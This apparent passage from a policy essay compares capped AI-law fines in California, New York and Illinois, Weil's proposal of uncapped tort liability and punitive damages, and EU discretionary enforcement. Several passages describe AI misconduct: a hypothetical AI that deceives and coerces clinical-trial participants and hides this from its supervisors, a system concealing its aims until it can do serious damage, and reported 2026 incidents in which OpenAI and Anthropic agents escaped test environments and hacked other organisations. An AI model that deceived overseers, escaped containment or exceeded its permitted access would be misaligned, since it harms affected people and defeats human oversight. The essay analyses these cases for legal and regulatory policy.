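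A known maximum makes planning easier too. A developer can set money aside, and an investor can be confident that a late report won't bankrupt the company. Where the law allows insurance against fines, an insurer can work out the most it would have to pay. Critics object that a fine a company can budget for becomes the price of breaking the rule.

### How New York's maximum fell to $1 million

Before California passed its present law, SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Critics had attacked SB 1047 for creating new liability for harm caused by AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 passed in 2025 with fines capped at $1 million per violation.

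New York started with much higher penalties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced that March, capped penalties at a share of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models.

| Version of the RAISE Act | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, March 2025 | 5% of training compute cost | 15% of training compute cost |
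| Passed, June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million |
| Amended, 2026 | $1 million | $3 million |

The first two versions set the same maximum fines for a developer that has spent $200 million on training compute. For one that has spent $10 billion, the original bill would have allowed fines of $500 million and then $1.5 billion. The switch to fixed sums therefore reduced the largest developers' maximum fines far more than the later, better-known cut of 90%.

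That second cut came from negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. In December 2025 she proposed replacing the whole Act with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says she reportedly wanted a flat $1 million penalty. Legislators won back the $3 million penalty for repeat violations and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

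Hochul's stated reason was consistency. In a statement quoted in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, she said that building on California's law created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. Her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces, covers safety frameworks, incident reports and a new state office, but does not mention the penalties. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had objected that New York's penalties were "significantly heavier" than California's (CCIA). In the New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors presented the $3 million maximum for repeat violations as an improvement on California's law. They said they had passed the bill even though technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken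 it.

New York moved towards California's figure for consistency, but consistency is no reason to think that $1 million is enough to deter anyone. The figure looks more like the result of bargaining than of an estimate of what developers gain from a breach.

### Why OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law

Illinois adopted New York's penalties with little political resistance. Its bill, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Akerman, a law firm. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

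OpenAI called SB 315 one of the country's strongest laws on frontier AI safety and said that California, New York and Illinois were starting to create a "de facto national framework" (Crowell & Moring). In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) had already recommended that California avoid duplicating or contradicting other governments' rules. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, the company published a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws. A developer already subject to California's and New York's requirements gives up little by accepting similar ones in Illinois, apart from the new yearly audit.

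Low penalties may also have been part of the appeal. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have freed frontier developers from liability for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI's support for both bills suggests that it preferred modest published fines to open-ended damages. A company would prefer such fines whether or not they made its models safer.

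OpenAI's later conduct is harder to explain by cost alone. After the Hugging Face incident, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI itself could then break the law in more ways. But none of the changes Constantin describes would raise the maximum fine.

### The burden on small companies

Even if fines are low, complying with the duties they enforce costs money. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) warned that keeping detailed records of safety tests could push smaller startups and research organisations out of the market. Audits could add to that burden, and in Illinois several industry groups argued that requiring them was premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed auditing standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'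 *Show Your Work* replies that the audits don't begin until 2028, and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise.

The revenue threshold answers most of the objection about size. Only developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year have to pay for an audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Smaller companies that train frontier models still have to publish a basic transparency report, but they can include it in documentation they already release with a model. Even the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, which few small startups could afford.

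City & State New York points out that many AI developers attract millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or no revenue. Such a company could fall below the revenue threshold and train a model as dangerous as OpenAI's without having to commission an audit or publish a safety framework.

### What low fines have to change

A $1 million fine can be large enough to make a developer file its paperwork. If an incident report costs $100,000 to prepare, the fine makes filing worthwhile as long as the chance of getting caught is above 10%. But if the report would reveal a fault that delays a product worth $1 billion, the fine is far too small to make the developer file it.

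Supporters of low fines can reply that getting caught harms a company beyond the fine itself, much as an arrest harms a person beyond the sentence. But lost customers and further investigations would then have to provide nearly all of the deterrence, which seems unlikely when the breach is a missing report. The case for published, capped fines therefore needs evidence that small fines that are likely to be imposed have changed companies' decisions when billions of dollars were at stake.

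## The case for uncapped tort liability

A developer that had to pay for all the harm its product caused would have a much stronger reason to delay a dangerous release than one facing a $1 million fine. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that lawsuits by injured people should be the main way of controlling the risks of advanced AI. He thinks current tort law is inadequate for this, so he proposes strict liability for the harm that the most advanced models cause, and punitive damages for the catastrophes they could have caused.

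### Making developers pay for the risks they create

Weil starts from the fact that developers impose much of the risk of AI on other people. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, he imagines a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a model and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world with it. The developer gains $50 billion on average. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the risk of losing everything costs its owners an average of only $1 million. But American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million risk of that costs the world an average of $80 billion. The developer would release the model even though the average harm is larger than its average gain.

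A tax could also make developers pay for risk, but Weil, who used to advocate a tax on carbon emissions, thinks lawsuits suit AI better, though he thinks taxes suit climate change. A government can tax carbon dioxide by the ton because every ton does about the same damage, whoever emits it. AI risk has no such unit, since two models of the same size can pose very different dangers. Someone injured by an AI system can also often tell which system did it, whereas a flood victim can't tell whose emissions caused the flood.

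He also thinks developers know much more than officials about how to make a model safer. A regulator writing a safety rule has to estimate the size of the risk and work out what would reduce it. Under strict liability, a court only needs to determine who caused the harm and what it cost, and the developer has to work out how to prevent such harm. A developer might wait six months for better tools for understanding what happens inside its models, a delay that a rulebook would probably not require.

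Uncapped liability deters a developer only if the developer takes the danger seriously. Managers who think a catastrophe is impossible won't expect to pay for one, however large the damages would be. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, also has to judge the risk.

### Strict liability

Under negligence, an injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. That is hard when nobody knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe. Courts also ask a fairly narrow question. If a driver hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Weil, quoted by AXRP, expects the same for AI. A court might ask whether a developer skipped a standard test, but probably not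 whether it should have built a different kind of model.

American product liability is strict in name, but Weil doesn't expect it to add much to negligence liability. Someone who sues over a product's design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is much like proving negligence. Liability for manufacturing defects really is strict, but the AI equivalent would be a developer shipping a model with the wrong weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. That isn't the kind of failure that worries Weil.

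Weil prefers the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand and rubble from someone's blasting that hits you. The tiger's owner and the person who set off the dynamite have to pay even if they were careful. Courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by considering how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does.

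Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, because only a few companies do it and the risks may be unusually large. But they warn that courts rarely add to the list of such activities and typically don't hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object after selling it. This limit on liability after a sale may matter less for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers than for a model that anyone can download.

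Strict liability could also keep useful products off the market. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion, give $3 billion of benefits to people who don't pay for it, and do $2 billion of harm. Society would be $2 billion better off with the model, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion, so it wouldn't release the model. Weil replies that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than let developers avoid paying for harm. That is a good answer in theory, but it depends on governments subsidising the right products. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could even leave potential victims worse off, if it raised the cost of their own insurance by more than the extra safety was worth.

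### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Even strict liability can't make a developer pay in full for a disaster that costs more than the developer owns. Weil's second reform would therefore charge the developer for the risk of such a disaster when one of its systems causes a smaller accident.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue. The damage is limited, but a system that deceives its supervisors could have done far more harm. The company that deployed it probably couldn't have been confident that it wouldn't.

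Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would divide the $2 billion among the participants, giving each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

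S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

| Term | Meaning | Value in the clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate | $2 billion |
| CP | Harm to this plaintiff | $100,000 |
| CT | Total expected harm that is small enough to compensate | $10 million |
| EP | How far precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe | Same as EA |
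| EA | The average of that measure over all injuries small enough to compensate | Same as EP |

EP is an elasticity, the ratio of two percentage changes. If precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

Suppose 50 of the participants fell ill because the system deceived them, and the other 50 because it misread a dosage table. Preventing deception would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, so EP is 1 for the first group. Checking dosages would reduce that risk much less, so EP is 0.2 for the second. The average, EA, is 0.6. Each deceived participant would then receive about $33.3 million in punitive damages and each of the others about $6.7 million, and the developer would still pay $2 billion in total.

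Because the formula uses only the ratio of EP to EA, it divides the damages among plaintiffs without reducing the total. If all 100 people had fallen ill from dosage errors, EP and EA would both be 0.2, and each person would still receive $20 million. A court would first have to decide whether the injuries were related closely enough to the catastrophic risk to justify any punitive damages.

The punitive damages also depend heavily on how CT is defined. Suppose that, before the trial, there was only a 50% chance that the system would injure anyone. The expected harm was then $5 million, so each participant's share doubles and the punitive damages come to $4 billion. The developer has a 50% chance of paying this, so it would expect to pay $2 billion, which matches the risk it took. But Weil also suggests measuring CT by the harm the system has actually done, which is $10 million. The punitive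 damages would then total $2 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only $1 billion for a $2 billion risk.

N is the hardest term to estimate. Weil proposes that specialists test a model for each way it might cause a catastrophe, estimating the chance that it is capable of doing so and the chance that it would if it could. For example, multiplying a 10% chance that the system is capable by a 2% chance that it would then act gives the 0.2% in his example. The sum over the scenarios would be a minimum, since the testers will miss some. The jury would have to use the risk a reasonable developer would have seen at the time, without adjusting it because an accident later happened.

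The punitive damages could themselves be more than the developer can pay. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion, or four years' revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They see lawsuits as a stopgap until the United States properly regulates frontier AI, and as a useful addition afterwards. They agree with Weil that courts can judge each case on its facts without first writing rules for a technology that changes quickly, that companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency, and that lawsuits can push a developer to do more than the regulations require.

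But a plaintiff has to prove that the developer caused the harm. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Some harms, such as interference in an election, don't injure any particular person in a way that courts can compensate. Cases can take years, and most settle, so judges get few chances to clarify the law.

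Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies that most underestimate the danger release the most models. If five developers have equally dangerous models, the one most optimistic about its own model's safety will probably launch first. A regulator could require the same basic precautions from all five, whatever they believed.

Weil agrees that courts may develop the law too slowly. He wants legislatures to set liability rules in advance, because developers respond to the liability they expect, before any court orders them to pay. He also admits that tort law can't deal with election interference, or with harm that one company causes by putting competitive pressure on its rivals to hurry. For example, if Meta released a powerful model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then became less careful, nobody could sue Meta for an accident at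 OpenAI.

The two sides are closer than they first appear, since neither would rely on lawsuits alone. They mostly disagree about how much regulators can know. Weil is surely right that an agency can't prescribe a reliable method for ensuring safety if developers don't have one. But an agency can still require a test that everyone agrees is worth running. Weil replies that a developer facing liability would run such a test anyway, but this is true only if the developer believes the danger is real.

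### What courts and legislatures would accept

Ryan Calo told Axios that courts probably won't hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, and Weil largely agrees. Weil considers strict liability a modest extension of an existing rule, but he thinks judges are unlikely to make that extension unless somebody persuades them that AI is unusually dangerous. He is more pessimistic about his proposed reform of punitive damages, and told AXRP that courts probably won't adopt it.

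Under long-standing rules, a plaintiff can get punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, so a developer that was merely negligent wouldn't owe them. Weil wants to remove this requirement because compensation alone can deter too little even when nobody was reckless. Polinsky and Shavell made a similar economic argument decades ago, but courts didn't follow it. One reason may be that many lawyers see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval, which seems out of place when a company did nothing outrageous.

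Constitutional limits on punitive damages are another obstacle in the US. In *BMW v. Gore*, the Supreme Court overturned an award of 500 times the plaintiff's compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's clinical-trial award is 200 times the compensation. If the award were limited to nine times the compensation, each participant could receive at most $900,000 in punitive damages, and the developer would pay a total of $90 million, or 4.5% of the $2 billion risk.

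Two other parts of the Court's reasoning could count against Weil's proposal. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Weil would have a company pay for injuries to outsiders that never happened. And in *BMW v. Gore*, the Court compared the award with the fines that legislatures had set for similar conduct. A developer could therefore cite the $1 million maximum fine in California's law as a reason to reduce a punitive award of billions.

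Weil thinks a statute could solve part of the problem by giving developers clear notice of what they might owe. But he concedes that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He hopes that a frightening incident will one day make legislatures consider banning the largest models, and that making developers pay for harm will then look like the moderate choice.

### Noisy awards

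Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, and each side's experts would give them very different figures. Two juries' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. Weil replies that awards only need to be right on average, because a developer decides what to do before it knows which jury it will get. He adds that a jury knows more than a regulator did before release, because jurors have seen how the system failed.

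In the basic model of deterrence, random errors in jury awards don't weaken deterrence if the awards are right on average and the company can pay the largest ones. But if juries are as likely to award $4 billion as nothing, a company with only $2.5 billion pays $1.25 billion on average instead of $2 billion, so large errors weaken deterrence even when juries are fair on average. There may also be too few cases for the errors to cancel out.

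A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one in which punitive damages rise with the number of warning signs an accident shows, such as the AI improving itself. Weil finds that formula arbitrary and doubts it would remove much discretion, since many of the signs are matters of degree. He would still welcome a law that set a formula whose terms juries could estimate more easily than those in his own. Developers could then better predict their punitive damages, although the total would have no cap.

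### Preventing only the small accidents

Weil's system depends on smaller accidents happening, or at least on developers expecting them. A developer might respond by preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits but doing nothing about the larger danger.

His formula discourages this up to a point. If the developer in the clinical-trial example halves the expected number of injured participants, CT falls to $5 million and each remaining plaintiff receives $40 million, so total punitive damages stay at $2 billion. If the developer instead halves the risk of catastrophe, total punitive damages fall to $1 billion, even if the system still injures 100 people.

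But if the developer prevents every small injury, nobody can sue and it pays nothing, however large the remaining risk is. Suppose preventing the small injuries would cost $50 million and save the developer $2 billion in punitive damages, while halving the risk of catastrophe would cost $500 million and save it $1 billion. It would prevent the small injuries and leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

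Weil accepts that liability won't deter enough if developers can be confident that no smaller accident will happen before a catastrophe. He doesn't see strong reasons to expect this, but he told AXRP that he doesn't know how often small failures and catastrophic ones share a cause. A system that can hide its aims until it is able to do serious damage may cause no small accidents, but its developer would still face a fine for skipping a safety test.

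### What Anthropic paid for pirated books

Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion for copying books from pirate libraries. Three authors sued the company in 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The judge ruled that training AI on copyrighted books was lawful, but left the claims over more than 7 million pirated copies to a jury. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025), Anthropic said it was under "inordinate pressure" to settle because it could have owed more than $1 trillion at trial.

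Such a large figure was possible because American copyright law offers statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of what the owner lost. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the range as $200 to $150,000 per work, with $750 as the usual minimum. At $150,000 each, damages for 7 million copies would total $1.05 trillion, but the settlement covers only 482,460 books that met conditions such as timely registration. Damages for these books would have been about $362 million at $750 each and about $72 billion at $150,000 each. Anthropic is paying about $3,000 per book, or 2% of the maximum.

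Some authors objected that the settlement was too small. The court replied that they could have lost at trial, and that a verdict of many billions might have violated the Constitution. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. In return, the settlement releases it from claims over its past copying of these books, but not from claims over its models' outputs or over anything it did from 25 August 2025 onward. Copyright owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the books by April 2026. The court gave final approval on 20 July. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were due to go out in the week of 23 November.

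The judge who first approved the deal said Anthropic could have bought some printed copies for as little as $1. Even at $20 a copy, the 482,460 books would have cost less than $10 million. The $1.5 billion payment is more than Anthropic saved by not buying the books, though it may not outweigh everything the company gained by getting them quickly.

The case is good evidence that private lawsuits can cost a developer far more than the maximum fines in the state AI laws, but it isn't a good example of open-ended tort liability. Copyright law caps the damages for each work, much as California's AI law caps the penalty for each violation, and the total was large because Anthropic copied so many works.

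### The injury and death suits against OpenAI

Suits over physical harm are closer to what Weil has in mind. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). On the same day, OpenAI described improvements it hoped to make to ChatGPT's safeguards. The lawsuit may have influenced this announcement, but so may the publicity around the death.

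OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its defence that the chatbot had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Strict liability wouldn't remove this dispute, since it makes a developer's precautions irrelevant but still lets the developer argue that something else caused the death.

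In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, filed the first lawsuit to link a chatbot to a homicide. Fortune (2025) reports that the estate sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI, accusing Microsoft of approving the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT while knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. OpenAI later objected to facing separate lawsuits over the two deaths. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, a federal judge let both continue, partly because ChatGPT might have contributed to one death and not the other.

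The number of cases grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 new suits from 13 and 14 October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accused the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Of the five private suits, one was a proposed class action over children's data and four were about harm to individuals, including a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who killed himself. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December the suit over his death was among 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

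These suits could make chatbots safer for vulnerable people without reducing catastrophic risks much. Better responses to users who mention suicide might prevent many of the deaths, but they wouldn't stop an AI agent from breaking into computers. In Weil's formula, EP would probably be low for these injuries.

The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test, is a better match. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model writing a computer worm during testing, with the worm then escaping and damaging machines around the world. They thought the model's developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. Iowa's suit now includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If Hugging Face also sued and won, it could recover its own losses, but it would have to prove malice or recklessness to recover anything for the greater harm the incident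 might have caused.

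## The case for regulators with wide discretion

A regulator can order changes to a dangerous model before it injures anyone, while a damages claim can't begin until someone is hurt. Supporters of discretionary enforcement want the law to set a high maximum fine and let the regulator choose among several remedies, with no commitment in advance to the size of any fine.

EU competition law has given regulators wide discretion over fines since the 1960s. Under the regulation in force until 2004, the European Commission could fine a large company anything from €1,000 to 10% of its yearly turnover for joining a cartel. The regulation named only two factors for the Commission to weigh, the gravity of the infringement and its duration. The present rules keep the 10% ceiling.

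### Keeping cartels from calculating their fines

Companies have repeatedly complained to the EU courts that they couldn't work out their fines in advance. In *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), members of a cartel in district-heating pipes objected that the Commission had calculated their fines under guidelines it adopted only after the infringement. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected the objection. It held that the Commission may raise fines at any time within the legal limits, and that companies can't rely on the level of past fines or on past methods of calculating them.

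In *SGL Carbon v Commission* (2008), the EU's lower court, then called the Court of First Instance and now the General Court, said it was important that fines are "not easily foreseeable by economic operators". The Commission therefore had to explain how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, but not how it arrived at each figure. According to a post on EUbusiness, the economic reason for this policy is that a company that can foresee a fine can weigh it against the profit from a cartel.

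SGL's own fine, for a cartel in carbon and graphite products, shows how little it could have foreseen.

| Step in the calculation | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount for gravity | | €21 million |
| The cartel lasted 11 years and 2 months | +110% | €44.1 million |
| SGL cooperated, but later than the others | −20% | €35.3 million |
| SGL was in financial difficulty and already owed fines for other cartels | −33% | €23.6 million |

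Under guidelines from 1998, the fine for a very serious infringement would probably start above €20 million, and the increase for duration was about 10% a year. A careful lawyer could have estimated both amounts by the time the cartel ended in 1999. But SGL had joined it in 1988, ten years before the guidelines, and nobody could have predicted the final one-third reduction. Morgan Crucible, a larger member of the same cartel, paid nothing because it reported the others first.

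### Legal certainty

The principle of fair notice that the US Supreme Court applied in *BMW v. Gore* has a counterpart in EU law, called legal certainty. In *Jungbunzlauer AG v Commission of the European Communities*, decided by the Court of First Instance in 2006, Jungbunzlauer, a member of a citric acid cartel, argued that the range of possible fines was too wide to satisfy this principle. It gave the example of ExxonMobil, which had a turnover of €248 billion and could in theory have been fined anything from €1,000 to €24.8 billion, about the gross national product of Luxembourg. Jungbunzlauer also noted that the record fine of 2001, €462 million, was almost 15 times the average for 1994 to 2000, although the Commission had relied on the same legal provision throughout.

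The company took the opposite view of deterrence from the Commission. It thought people obey the law more when they know the penalty for each offence, and that this is why criminal codes attach different penalties to different offences.

The judges disagreed, holding that a company doesn't have to know the exact fine in advance and that a fine which can vary within "sufficiently circumscribed" limits may deter better. They thought the Commission's discretion was narrow enough because the Commission can't exceed the ceiling, has to treat similar cases alike and must give reasons that a court can review. The Court of Justice had further limited that discretion in *Dansk Rørindustri*, holding that once the Commission publishes guidelines, it has to follow them or risk losing in court.

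The chemical company Degussa brought a similar challenge after the Commission fined it for a cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive. In *Degussa AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2006), the Court of First Instance reduced the €118 million fine but dismissed most of Degussa's case. The Court of Justice rejected Degussa's appeal in 2008 and confirmed that the legal basis for the fines was certain enough, according to a Commission memo on European Sources Online.

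Whether unpredictable fines deter better than predictable ones is an empirical question that judges aren't well placed to settle. But even if uncertainty doesn't deter, discretion lets an authority use what it learns from investigating a breach, including how much the company gained, which legislators couldn't have known. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court of Justice listed the profit a company could make from a cartel among the factors that determine how serious its infringement is.

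Suppose officials found documents showing that the developer in the earlier example gained $1 billion by skipping a safety test. They could fine it $2 billion, the break-even point in that example, under a 10% ceiling but not under the AI Act's 3% ceiling. Keeping the size of the fine secret wouldn't help either, because the developer could see from its own accounts that even the largest possible fine was smaller than its gain. Under the AI Act, the case for discretion therefore has to rest mostly on remedies other than fines.

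### Remedies without a published price

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers the AI Office has over the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, using independent experts and access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to take the model off the market. These powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine.

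A developer can't budget for an ordered change as it can for a fine, because the work required depends on what officials find and ask for. Adding a filter might take a few engineers a week, while rebuilding the environment where the company tests its models could delay the next release by months.

Withdrawal could cost much more, but the AI Office can take a model off the market only in the EU. The earlier estimate that about seven weeks off the market would deter the developer assumed a worldwide withdrawal. If a quarter of the developer's $10 billion in yearly sales are in the EU, a withdrawal there would have to last almost seven months.

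The developer would also have to believe that officials would order its model off the market. A year off the EU market would cost it $2.5 billion. Together with the maximum fine, that loss would deter the developer only if it expected a withdrawal in more than 56% of the cases in which the authority catches it. Officials might well order one less often than that, because a withdrawal also hurts the hospitals and businesses that rely on the model.

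The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made companies delete models. In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, of misleading users about face recognition. Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission, and had to destroy any algorithms it had derived from the data.

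A similar order could force a frontier developer to delete a model that cost billions of dollars to train. But the FTC's complaints were about how the two companies had obtained or used personal data, not about dangerous models. Both settled, so no court decided whether the agency could have forced them to delete anything. Deletion would also achieve little once outsiders had downloaded a model's weights.

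Discretion can also make enforcement gentler. The Commission can settle cases about models, like those about AI systems, by making a developer's commitments binding. Christoph notes that competition law has a very similar procedure. He warns that if the first such negotiations produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the AI Office doesn't want a confrontation.

### The first inquiries under the AI Act

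In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The European Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies by 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers began, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't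 break out of.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal case.

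The Commission may not have a case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but it isn't clear that an accidental escape counts as such a test.

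People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The argument seems stronger for a company that already sells powerful models in the EU than for one that has released nothing. But if the courts side with the lawyers, the Commission's wide choice of penalties won't matter, because neither company will have broken the Act.

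American officials have more laws to choose from. Axios reported that state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. The request protects evidence while they decide whether to sue and under which law, and it contains no accusation. Broad older laws may cover conduct, such as the Hugging Face incident, that nobody had in mind when drafting a newer list of offences, but OpenAI then can't look up a single maximum penalty.

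### Political pressure and unequal treatment

People have more reason to lobby an official who is free to choose the penalty. The European Commission, which decides on fines under the AI Act, also negotiates trade with the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. In September 2025 it reportedly postponed an antitrust fine against Google because its trade commissioner was worried about American tariffs. It fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. The pressure evidently caused some hesitation, but it didn't prevent a large fine.

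State attorneys general in California, New York and Illinois are elected, so they may be tempted to pursue an unpopular company or to spare a large local employer.

Supporters of discretion can reply that politics affects published fines too. New York's maximum fell by 90% during negotiations with the governor, and that cut benefited every large developer at once. When the Commission sets a fine, it has to defend its reasons in court. This is a fair answer for fines that are too high or plainly inconsistent, but a weaker one for cases that officials quietly decide not to open, because a judge then has no decision to examine.

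Companies also worry that an authority will treat them differently from their rivals. The Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* that the European Commission doesn't have to repeat a fine reduction it gave for similar conduct in an earlier case. Two companies that cooperate equally well in different years may therefore pay different amounts.

Some differences in how developers are treated under the AI Act are deliberate. The Commission has said it will place more trust in developers that sign its voluntary code of practice and send more requests for information to those that don't. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent company that hasn't signed, and thinks the difference in treatment could encourage others to sign. The policy is at least public, so a developer can decide which treatment it prefers. A flat fine is also unequal in one sense, since it takes a much larger share of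 a smaller company's revenue.

### Slow and thinly staffed authorities

Discretion needs more staff than a fixed schedule, because officials have to investigate each case and justify the remedy they choose. Christoph describes the AI Office unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as smaller still. He cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has also given the office more systems to supervise.

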